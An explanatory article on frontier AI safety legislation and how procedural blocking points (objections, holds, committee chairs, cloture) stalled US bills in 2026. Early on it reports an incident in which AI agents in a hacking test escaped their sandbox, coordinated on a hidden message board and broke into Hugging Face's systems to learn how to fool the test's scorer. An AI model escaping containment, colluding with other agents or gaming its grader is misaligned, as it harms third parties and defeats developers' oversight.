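# Regulating frontier AI risk, and how a single vote can stall safety rules

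## What frontier AI rules are for, and where a bill can be stopped

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws, enacted and proposed, that put safety duties on the companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments have tried to write such laws since 2023. By early December 2026, three US states (California, New York and Illinois) had enacted one. The European Union had its AI Act, which also covers much else, and the US Congress had several bills but no statute. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's increasingly urgent warnings as running into intransigence in Washington. Procedure also matters, because legislatures often let a few people, and sometimes one person, stop a bill that a majority might pass.

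### Frontier models and the harms in view

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. This definition is too vague for a statute, so legislators usually use the amount of computation that went into training as a proxy. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53 and the first state law of its kind, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer.

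The rules target catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Illinois uses much the same list, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). These laws do not cover job losses, biased decisions or most other concerns about AI.

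An incident in July 2026 showed what the second and third of those forms can look like on a smaller scale. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability inside a sandbox, a test environment without open internet access. From 8 July, agents (models working on their own with software tools) exploited a flaw in a service inside the sandbox and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the break-in on 21 July. It called the actions unintended and attributed most of them to a research model it had never planned to release.

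OpenAI also let three outside researchers investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were using an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The incident was far from a mass-casualty event, but the models did get past their developer's controls and attack an outside company for the sake of a test result.

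### The main kinds of rule

Legislators have proposed six main ways of dealing with such risks:

- Safety frameworks: the developer publishes a written plan for testing its models for dangerous abilities and for what it will do about them.
- Incident reports: the developer tells a government office about a serious failure within a fixed time, which in California is normally 15 days.
- Outside audits: an independent body checks whether the developer complies. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the Illinois act of 6 July 2026 as the first state law to require this every year.
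- Pre-release access: a government body gets to examine a model a set number of days before its release.
- Power to block a release: a regulator can keep a dangerous model off the market.
- Liability: a developer has to answer in court for harm, for example because a statute gives it a duty of care. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted such a duty.

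The first three mostly produce information. A power to block goes much further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious federal proposals in Congress in early December, one of them still a discussion draft, and all three include such a power. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go as far as requiring a licence, barring release until the government approves. Hashim and colleagues add that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

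The Hugging Face case shows a limit of rules that apply only at release, because OpenAI did not intend to release the model that did most of the damage. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Its duty to report incidents is narrow. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophe that has happened. A break-in that hurts nobody and costs far less than a billion dollars could fit only the fourth, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

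### A bill's path through Congress

A blocking point is a stage at which a person or body can stop a bill that others support. The usual route through Congress has many of them, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes that route in detail.

Any member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill without a colleague's permission. But the bill stays pending only until it passes or the two-year Congress adjourns for good, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislative History*. The current Congress convened on 3 January 2025, so its unfinished bills will expire by early January 2027.

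The bill then goes to a committee, where the chair is the first blocking point. Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, and the chair, always a member of the majority party, picks the ones that get attention. A chair who dislikes a bill can block it by leaving it off the agenda. The chair normally also chooses the text for the markup, the session at which the committee amends a bill and votes on it, and can replace the sponsor's text with a new draft. The second blocking point is the vote at the end of the markup, when a majority of the committee must agree to send the bill to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to pass, so bills are seldom voted down at this stage.

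A bill that gets out of committee goes on a calendar, a list of business that the chamber may take up. Many bills never leave the calendar. In the House, the majority party's leaders control whether a bill reaches the floor. They can schedule it under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting. Or they can ask the Rules Committee, where their party outnumbers the other by nine to four, to set terms that let the bill pass by a simple majority. If they do neither, the bill usually stays on the calendar.

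Power in the Senate rests less with leaders and more with individual senators. The quick way to move a bill is unanimous consent, which works only if no senator objects. On 29 September 2026, one objection blocked that route for Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A senator can also place a hold by warning party leaders of an objection in advance, and the leader may then decide not to ask for consent.

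The slow way is cloture, the vote that ends debate. It requires a motion signed by 16 senators, a wait of two session days and then votes from three-fifths of the Senate, normally 60 of 100. Up to 30 more hours of debate can follow. Supporters may have to go through this once to bring the bill up and again to reach a vote on passing it. So 41 senators can stop a bill, and even one can make it take up days of floor time that the majority leader may want for something else.

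The bill then goes to the other chamber, which has its own chairs and leaders. Both chambers must agree to identical text. The second chamber usually accepts the first chamber's version. Otherwise, the two trade amendments or appoint a joint conference committee to negotiate a compromise, and each chamber must approve the result.

The last blocking point is the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, but it rarely does, so it typically has to accommodate the president's position earlier in the process, as the Congressional Research Service points out. If the president does nothing, the bill normally becomes law. In some cases where Congress has adjourned in the meantime, the bill fails instead, which makes the final days of a Congress a risky time to send over a contested bill.

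### California and the European Union

Bills in a US state go through a similar process but can be stopped at different points. In California, according to the California Budget & Policy Center, a bill passes through one or more policy committees and then an appropriations committee, which considers its cost. Bills that would cost more than $150,000 in the Assembly, or as little as $50,000 in the state Senate, generally go on the "suspense file". Twice a year, the appropriations committees announce decisions on hundreds of these bills in quick succession. A bill the committee holds cannot advance that year, and the chair typically gives no public reason. On the floor, most bills need only a simple majority, which is 41 of 80 votes in the Assembly and 21 of 40 in the Senate. The second house repeats the process, and the governor can then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of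 each house and is extremely rare.

The European Union spreads the power to block a law more widely. The Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* describes a process in which the European Commission proposes a law, which passes only if the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments vote, agree on the same text within three readings. The Commission can also block a law by not proposing it, since with few exceptions nobody else can make the formal proposal.

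A single government has much less power to block a proposal in the Council of the EU. According to the Council's *Qualified majority*, a proposal needs the support of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population, and a blocking minority must include at least four states. Abstentions count as votes against. National vetoes remain only in what the Council calls a limited number of sensitive areas.

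### Why doing nothing is a decision

Under all these procedures, the law stays as it was if nothing passes, so opponents can block a new rule by winning at any one stage. As an invented example, a bill in Congress might face seven hurdles (the chair, the committee vote and the floor in each chamber, and then the president), with an independent 90% chance of clearing each. It would become law with probability 0.9^7, or about 48%. Real hurdles are not independent, because a bill that is popular in one chamber will often be popular in the other, so 48% is probably too low for a bill with such good odds at each step. But opponents can also choose which stage to contest, and they will pick the one where they are strongest.

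When a bill stalls, existing law stays in place, which can help supporters of AI regulation as well as opponents. Now that SB 53 is in force, a company that wants Congress to override it needs a federal bill to get past the same chairs and the same 60-vote threshold. Defenders of the California law need to block the federal bill at only one of those points.

The executive branch can act even when Congress does not. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A later administration could drop that demand without asking Congress, which is one reason to want a statute.

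### Four outcomes and three kinds of single vote

News reports tend to confuse four possible outcomes for a safety rule. A bill is blocked when someone with the power to refuse it objects, vetoes it or votes it down. This happens on a specific date, and the person responsible can usually be named. Being blocked doesn't necessarily end the effort to pass a bill. Belmore reported two days after the objection that Warner would keep pushing.

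A bill is stalled when it makes no progress even though nobody has formally refused it. On the day of the objection to Warner's bill, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators in separate cross-party talks could even introduce a bill before the election. It is much harder to say who is responsible for a stall like this than for a formal objection.

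A rule can be weakened before it passes. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, legislators added exemptions to SB 53, such as one for information that is already public in much the same form, and limited the duty to have a safety framework to large developers. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and instead required an annual report with recommendations to the legislature. Some of these changes are arguably just better drafting. It is harder to say that about the change to the attorney general's role, because updating the definition now takes a new bill, which can be blocked at any of the points where other bills can.

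A rule is postponed when the date it starts to bind moves back after legislators have enacted it or a government has promised it. If a statute sets the date, moving it usually takes another statute, and the people who want the delay then have to win at every stage.

"Single vote" can also mean several things. It can mean one person's refusal, such as a senator's objection or a chair's decision to leave a bill off the agenda. It can mean one official's veto, such as Governor Gavin Newsom's in September 2024 of SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill on frontier models. It can also mean a margin of one. In May 2025 the House passed, by 215 to 214, a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, and any one of the 215 could have defeated it by switching sides. Each kind of obstacle is overcome differently. Sixty senators with several days to spare can get past one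 colleague's objection, two-thirds of both houses can override a governor's veto, and the losing side of a one-vote defeat needs to persuade only one member to switch.

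## One senator's objection: unanimous consent in the US Senate

On 29 September 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sought unanimous consent for his AI safety bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey spoke for the bill. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, and the request failed without a vote. It is hard to say how much difference his objection made.

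### What the bill would do

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) set out the main provisions. The bill would create an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department, and the board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls for AI developers. Frontier developers would also have to:

- put safety plans in place;
- give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release;
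- report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incident poses an imminent threat to national security.

The board is the part of Warner's bill that goes furthest beyond California's SB 53, which requires a developer to write its own safety framework and follow it. Under Warner's bill, a public body would write standards that developers had to meet. The bill's ordinary reporting deadline, though, is looser than California's 15 days.

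Pre-release access would give the board time to test a model and raise an alarm before the public could use it. Access alone would not let the board stop the release, which would depend on what its standards required and the penalties for violating them. For a model kept in-house, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, only the standards, safety plans and incident reports would apply.

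The sponsors described the bill's size differently. In a press release that Targeted News Service carried on 24 September, Schatz's office called it "sweeping legislation". On the floor five days later, Warner said it was "as pared down as possible". Both descriptions are fair. The list of duties is short, and Warner had put other concerns into other bills. In July, for example, Sen. Warner's office (2026) announced a bill against AI-generated sexual abuse material, with its own testing process and a right for survivors to sue. But the September bill leaves the content of the safety standards to the board, which could end up regulating a great deal.

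### Why Warner tried this route

On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Within days, the outlook had worsened. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that President Trump still opposed regulation. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window to act before the November midterm elections as "essentially shut".

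Outside groups were pressing the Senate at the same time. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in a 16 September letter to the Senate's two party leaders, asking for safety standards that the government would set and enforce (ARI, 2026). The signatories cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts.

Warner and Schatz introduced their bill on 24 September. Warner told reporters that day that he would ask for unanimous consent in the afternoon, but he did not expect to get it. "Probably won't happen, but I'm going to keep pushing," he said, according to *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026). The request that Cruz blocked came the following Tuesday.

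Requesting unanimous consent can be useful even when the sponsor expects an objection. An opponent who would rather let the bill sit in committee has to object publicly on the floor or find a colleague who will. Many senators explain their objections, as Cruz did, so the sponsor learns what to negotiate.

### How a unanimous consent request works

Under the Senate's ordinary rules, a bill needs three readings, usually goes to a committee, and is open to debate and amendment on the floor with few limits. These rules protect individual senators, and any senator can insist on them. A senator who requests unanimous consent is asking all 100 senators to waive those protections for one bill. Nobody counts votes on the request because a single objection is enough to keep the normal procedure in place, even if a majority supports the bill.

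The sponsor gets the floor and asks the Senate to take up the bill, treat it as read and pass it. If a committee has the bill, the sponsor also asks the Senate to take it back from the committee. The senator presiding then asks whether anyone objects. A senator can object at once or "reserve the right to object" and speak first. If anyone objects, the request fails. The objector does not have to give a reason or find a second senator to agree. If no one objects, the bill passes immediately.

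Objections on the floor are less common than this might suggest, because party leaders usually check for them in advance. Their staff send every senator's office a message, known as a hotline, asking whether the senator would object to passing a bill. A senator who says yes has placed a hold. The leader can still request unanimous consent, but then the senator or an ally has to object on the floor, and the leader has wasted time and annoyed a colleague. So leaders generally wait until the dispute is settled. Since 2011 the Senate has required senators to disclose their holds in the *Congressional Record*, the official account of its proceedings, within two session days, but it has little means of enforcing this.

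The Senate passes most of its bills by unanimous consent, usually after a committee has dealt with them. According to Legilist (2026), a site that tracks legislation, one such bill went to Cruz's committee in January 2025. The committee approved it with a replacement text in February 2026, Cruz formally reported it to the Senate on 22 April, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 11 May, almost 16 months after it went to the committee. Another bill, also according to Legilist, went through the same committee and passed in under eight months. Warner made his request five days after introducing his bill.

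### Objections, holds, filibusters and votes

News reports often use "block" for several different acts, which differ in how many senators they require and how the other side can respond.

| Act | What the senator does | What it stops | How others can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection | Refuses a unanimous consent request on the floor | That request only | Win the senator over, or bring the bill up by motion |
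| Hold | Warns party leaders of an objection in advance | Usually the request, because the leader doesn't make it | The leader makes the request anyway, or brings the bill up by motion |
| Filibuster | Keeps debate going, or threatens to | A final vote | Cloture, normally with 60 votes |
| Vote against | Votes no in a roll call | Nothing, unless enough others do the same | A majority |

Cruz's objection stopped Warner's request but did not change the bill's legal status. Senate rules set no limit on how often a sponsor can ask, so Warner could have repeated the request the next day.

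Warner could also negotiate with Cruz, or try to attach his text as an amendment to a bill that Congress felt it had to pass, such as the annual defence bill. Or he could avoid the committee by using a Senate rule that puts a bill straight on the calendar when a senator objects after its second reading. But that would only make the bill eligible for debate. By custom the majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota, decides which bills the Senate takes up, and Thune was working with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a different AI bill.

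### How many days a contested bill takes

An objection has force because the alternative is slow. Suppose that Thune had agreed to bring up Warner's bill, that 60 senators supported it, and that its opponents used all the time the rules allow. Suppose too that the Senate sat for about ten hours a day. The timetable would look roughly like this:

1. On day 1, Thune moves to take up the bill, and supporters file a cloture motion to end debate on that question.
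2. On day 3, the Senate votes for cloture. Up to 30 more hours of debate follow, which lasts until about the end of day 5.
3. The Senate then agrees to take up the bill, and supporters file a cloture motion on the bill itself.
4. On day 7, the Senate votes for cloture again. Another 30 hours run until about the end of day 9, when the Senate can pass the bill.

That comes to about nine session days, or more than two weeks if the Senate meets four days a week. For up to 60 hours of that time, the Senate can do little else without unanimous consent. A dispute over amendments could add more cloture votes. If the opponents gave up their debating time after each cloture vote, the process would still take five session days because of the two waiting periods.

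Cruz objected on Tuesday 29 September. On Thursday 1 October, Belmore reported that the Senate had left Washington and that Warner expected Congress to be away until after the elections on 3 November. Even with 60 votes and the majority leader's help, Warner could not have completed the cloture process that week. The objection, which took only a few minutes, therefore delayed the bill by at least five weeks.

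Warner probably did not have 60 votes either. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so they would have needed at least 13 Republicans. Warner said on the floor that every member he had talked to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act, but that is much weaker than support for his bill. Roll Call identified one Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, who publicly favoured mandatory testing of frontier models before release, but Hawley was planning his own legislation on liability.

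### Cruz's reasons and the sponsors' answers

Cruz said he shared the concerns about AI safety. His first complaint was that the bill would give too much authority to the new board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges".

In his main argument on the floor, Schatz asked whether anyone trusted companies heading for some of the largest stock market flotations in history to regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. He made a similar case shortly afterwards in an interview with Grube (2026), *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, arguing that AI agents were already escaping and doing real harm.

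This is a good argument against voluntary rules, but it doesn't fully answer Cruz's complaint. Someone can want binding rules and still worry about giving one agency the power to write them, apply them and decide who has broken them. The sponsors could address that worry and keep the bill binding by letting developers appeal to a court. If Cruz meant that a judge must approve each decision before it takes effect, the drawback would be greater, since a 45-day access period leaves little time for a hearing. Cruz's phrase could mean either, and Roll Call's account of the debate doesn't include a reply from the sponsors about judges.

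Cruz and Warner disagree more deeply over state law. Cruz said that any federal standards must also deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", and Roll Call noted that both he and the Trump administration had favoured preemption over the past two years. Warner argued that safety should come first, because if Congress did not get it right, it might also miss its chance on the workforce, liability and national security. But Cruz treats preemption as a condition of a federal law, so for him a bill that postpones it is incomplete.

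Schatz and Kim were unlikely to accept that condition. Both had backed a bill that Schatz's office presented as a repeal of "Trump's AI moratorium", the president's attempt to hold back state AI laws. The ARI letter also asked Congress for a federal floor that would let states go further. A longer debate might not have produced agreement on this point.

Cruz also described AI development as an economic and ideological race with China. Warner had addressed that argument two weeks earlier in a PBS News interview, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), saying the country could strengthen AI safety without losing the race. How much the bill would slow American developers depends largely on whether they could use the 45-day access period for testing they would have done anyway.

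Finally, Cruz warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner" and said that both parties had to be involved. His warning was well founded for this bill, which was five days old and didn't yet have a number. No committee had held a hearing on it, and the three senators promoting it were all Democrats. Hearings can improve a proposal like this one, which would create a new regulator with open-ended power to set standards.

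Kim answered that the safety incidents AI companies had disclosed in recent weeks showed the urgency of the issue. He also acknowledged the steps that some companies had taken and called the bill one part of a comprehensive approach. Schatz, however, told reporters that the Senate should return before the election if AI caused a catastrophe, but should otherwise take up the issue in the lame-duck session. If the issue could wait until November, the case for passing the bill that afternoon without a hearing was weak.

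But Cruz himself chaired the committee best placed to hold the missing hearing. He and Klobuchar had told Everett and Gold that the committee would not act on their own bill before the election, and Cruz said this frustrated him. The sponsors could reasonably doubt that waiting would get them a hearing soon.

### Did one senator stop the law?

Cruz's objection was enough to defeat the request. It does not follow that the bill would have become law without him.

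Any other senator could have objected, and one had objected to an AI bill two weeks earlier. On 16 September, Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked a bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul*). Kennedy had asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). The bill would have required an emergency shutdown mechanism in advanced AI models sold in the United States. The companies, not the government, would have decided when to use it, according to a report by the news agency Anadolu (relayed in Mark, 2026, *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill*).

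Kennedy belonged to the majority party and his bill left the most important decision to the developers, but it still failed at the same step as Warner's. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026) presented the episode as part of wider gridlock in Congress over AI. If Cruz had missed the session on 29 September, Paul or another Republican could have objected in his place.

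The House was another obstacle. Republican leaders control its agenda, and Speaker Mike Johnson had attended a White House meeting between Trump and technology executives that same day. Johnson promised that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to any legislation. House members were about to leave to campaign, so a bill passed by the Senate would probably have had to wait at least until the lame-duck session.

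When a reporter asked President Trump why people should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Later that day the White House released a voluntary agreement, signed by Trump and the executives, that made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. The agreement said that turning its steps into law might make sense "over time". Trump could still have signed Warner's bill if it had reached him, but nothing he said that day suggested he wanted it.

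If the Senate had passed the bill without a single objection, Johnson would have had to explain why he was holding up a bill that no senator had opposed, and a veto would have looked open to an override. But Cruz's absence alone would not have been enough for that to happen. Unanimous consent would have required more than 50 Republicans to let a Democratic bill create a new regulator five weeks before an election. If the Senate had been willing to do that, the politics of AI would already have been very different.

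Cruz blocked the request for unanimous consent, but his objection was only one of several obstacles the bill faced, and probably not the hardest to overcome. It is therefore misleading to say that one senator stopped the law.

### The NO FAKES Act, a day later

Cruz objected to Warner's bill, which had skipped the usual steps. The next day he also objected to a bill that had gone through them, so the skipped steps may not fully explain his objection to Warner's.

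The NO FAKES Act would let people sue over deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of a real person's voice or appearance. It deals with a different harm from Warner's bill and would place no safety duties on frontier developers, but its Republican sponsor, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, used the same procedure when she asked for unanimous consent on 30 September. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which drew on reporting by Politico, Cruz said the bill was not ready. He feared it might cover satire, such as articles in The Onion, or the AI-generated images and videos that Trump shares on social media. Blackburn denied that it threatened free speech. Cruz said he was happy to work with her, "but at least as of now, I object."

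The bill's history makes this objection more striking than the previous day's. Chris Coons of Delaware, a Democratic co-sponsor, called it the "most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is" and pointed out that it had been through hearings and markups. The bill had support in both parties, and Cruz himself had voted for it in committee over the summer.

A senator who votes for a bill in committee and then objects to it on the floor isn't necessarily being inconsistent, since senators sometimes vote to advance a bill that they expect to change before it passes. Concerns about satire are also specific enough for a sponsor to address by amending the text. Still, the case shows that committee work doesn't protect a bill from a single objection. It gives the sponsors a better argument and the objector fewer procedural complaints, but the objector can still refuse on the substance.

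Cruz may have had reasons to object beyond the bill's text. Raw Story described the clash as part of a feud dating to 2025, when his deal with Blackburn for a five-year moratorium on state AI rules collapsed. More recently, negotiators had tried to combine NO FAKES with preemption and children's online safety in one package. Cruz reportedly did not help broker an agreement, and he told Trump that the package had no realistic path through the Senate. None of this proves that his free-speech concerns were a pretext. But a senator can object because of disputes that have little to do with the bill on the floor, and since colleagues cannot immediately outvote the objector, sponsors may have to settle those disputes too.

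Unanimous consent sometimes works for AI bills. The Take It Down Act, Cruz's own law against publishing sexually explicit images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated, passed the Senate that way in February 2025. Cruz told the Senate on 30 September that it was the only major AI-related bill enacted in the current Congress. The act dealt with a narrow and widely condemned form of abuse. Warner was asking for a new regulator with a broad mandate, which is much harder to get all 100 senators to accept.

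### The bill since September

In the week of Cruz's objection, the Senate passed two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax authority, so it had not turned against his legislation in general. His AI bill had not become law by early December. If it still has not when this Congress ends, he will have to reintroduce it and start over.

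## Committees and floor time: how bills stall without a vote

Cruz had to object in public to stop Warner's bill. A committee chair, a Senate majority leader or a Speaker of the House can stop a bill more easily by never scheduling it, without having to explain why. Most of the AI safety bills before Congress in 2026 stalled in committee or waiting for a floor vote.

### How a stall differs from a defeat

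A bill that nobody schedules for a vote stays formally alive, and members who would rather not choose between AI companies and safety campaigners never have to. Without a roll call, which records how each member voted, sponsors don't learn how many votes they lack, and voters have no recorded vote to hold members to.

A stall is harder to interpret than a vote. A leader may hold back a bill because it would pass and he opposes it, or because it would fail and the debate would waste several days. The two cases look the same from outside, but only in the first has one person overruled a majority.

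The Senate majority leader controls the floor only by custom, but the presiding officer calls on the leader first when several senators want to speak. The leader can use this priority to offer amendments until the Senate's precedents allow no more, which keeps other senators from attaching their own bills. The Speaker has firmer tools, since the majority party controls the Rules Committee and members need the Speaker's recognition to use the fast procedure. Leaders can also speed a bill up, since either chamber can vote on a bill that no committee has approved.

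Disputes over which committee is in charge can cause further delay. The Speaker may send one House bill to several committees, each with its own chair and priorities. AI safety bills are prone to this because they assign the work to different departments. A bill from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would put oversight in the Commerce Department. A Senate bill from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the Energy Department test models. A third, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down, as Roll Call reported. Different committees oversee these departments, so a compromise between the bills would involve more committee chairs.

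### Ways round a refusal

House members can force a vote with a discharge petition. The bill must have been in committee for at least 30 legislative days (roughly, days the House meets), and 218 members, a majority of the full House, must sign. After seven more legislative days, a member who signed can call for the vote. The signatures are public, so members of the Speaker's party who sign are openly defying their leader. The minority party needs a few of their signatures to reach 218.

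Petitions occasionally work. In November 2025, one forced a House vote on releasing the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and the bill passed 427 to 1. But the petition reached 218 signatures only when Adelita Grijalva, an Arizona Democrat, took her seat seven weeks after winning a special election. Speaker Johnson had delayed the petition for weeks by keeping the House in recess and not swearing her in.

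Senators can move to discharge a bill from committee, but opponents can filibuster the motion, so it offers little advantage over the ordinary route. Senators more often try to attach a stalled bill to one that must pass, usually the defence authorisation, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades.

Attaching a provision to the defence bill works best when no influential member opposes it. The leaders of the two armed services committees negotiate the final text, mostly in private. Before accepting a provision from outside their field, they customarily consult the chair and the senior minority member of the committee responsible for the subject. For most AI safety proposals in the Senate, those would be Cruz and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee. A sponsor who uses the defence bill to avoid a committee chair will therefore probably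 still have to deal with that chair.

### The Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune talks

In September 2026, Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate AI safety bill that nobody had introduced. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described it as the bill most likely to lead to action that year. Cruz could schedule the markup and Thune the floor debate, so two of the three negotiators controlled the stages at which chairs and leaders usually stop a bill.

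In the previous Congress, the Commerce Committee approved an AI bill from Thune and Klobuchar, but it expired when that Congress ended. Aides told Roll Call that the new draft built on that bill.

Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, set out the main terms on 11 September:

- Developers of the most capable models would owe a duty of care, meaning that they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
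- The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.
- States could no longer enforce their own laws on some of these risks, such as a model helping someone design a nuclear or biological weapon.

Negotiators were also considering letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). None of this was settled, and the senators had published no text. The court challenge suggests that when Cruz asked for "independent judges" on 29 September, he may have meant court review after the government had acted.

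Cantwell was not at the talks, though she had given the negotiators feedback. She opposed a light-touch approach, as well as preemption if the federal standard was too weak. She also wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could assist with cyberattacks or with biological and nuclear weapons. Cruz's post about the talks mentioned only biological and nuclear threats. Although the post was not draft legislation, the difference mattered because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. Stan identified control of the safety tests as the main point in dispute.

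On 15 September, Thune still thought the bill was the "right approach", but he was unsure whether it would get traction. His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, did not expect a vote, citing the short time left and the party's other priorities. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold reported that the bill had stalled. Cruz told them the parties had not yet reached an agreement, so any markup "would have to be during a lame duck".

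The Senate's 60-vote threshold affects a bill long before anyone files for cloture. Cruz could have held a markup without Democratic consent, and the Republican majority on his committee could have approved a bill alone. But with 53 Republicans in the Senate, the bill would have needed at least seven Democrats to get past a filibuster, and a deal with Klobuchar alone might not have won over six others while Cantwell was objecting. A markup without a deal would mostly have shown how far apart the parties were.

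Cruz clearly contributed to the stall once, when he used his power as chair to cancel a markup planned before the August recess. According to Stan, Cruz said he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. Nobody could appeal the decision, and the negotiators lost the last quiet stretch before the election campaign. Cruz is harder to blame for the September standstill, since he seems to have wanted a bill, though perhaps a narrower one than Cantwell would support. The talks also held back other sponsors, because while the chair and the majority leader were working on their own draft, they had little reason to give committee or floor time to anyone else's.

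The parties moved no closer to a deal after the talks stalled. On 7 October, Cantwell released her own six-point framework, described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, would set standards for frontier models. The government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. The framework had no legislative text and left the penalties undecided. Earlier in the year, Cantwell had co-sponsored a Republican bill for voluntary testing standards. Her demands had grown with the summer's incidents, so a deal in October would have required more concessions than one in the spring.

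Senator Kennedy predicted in September that an AI bill would probably be impossible even in the lame-duck session. So far he has been right about this bill. By early December there was no public report that Cruz's committee had held the markup or that the three senators had introduced their bill.

### The FRONTIER Act and the House floor

The main House bill made more visible progress. It began as a discussion draft, dated 2 June 2026, by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The draft, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), opened with a title on governing frontier AI.

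The draft quickly drew criticism from several sides. One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft's preemption of state laws also met opposition on the right. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

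The sponsors then spent seven weeks collecting comments and rewriting, which is roughly what a discussion draft is for. They kept the parts on the Commerce Department, narrowed the preemption and sharpened the provisions on audits and incident reports. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new version, according to a press release archived by Capitol Releases.

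On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, presented it as a risk-based national framework. The House sent the bill, H.R. 9925, to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, each for the provisions in its field, so its sponsors had two chairs to satisfy from the first day.

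The House then left for its August recess. In late August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, was using the recess to push for a September markup, where he hoped to add language on containing models during tests. But on 9 September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page still showed the bill pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

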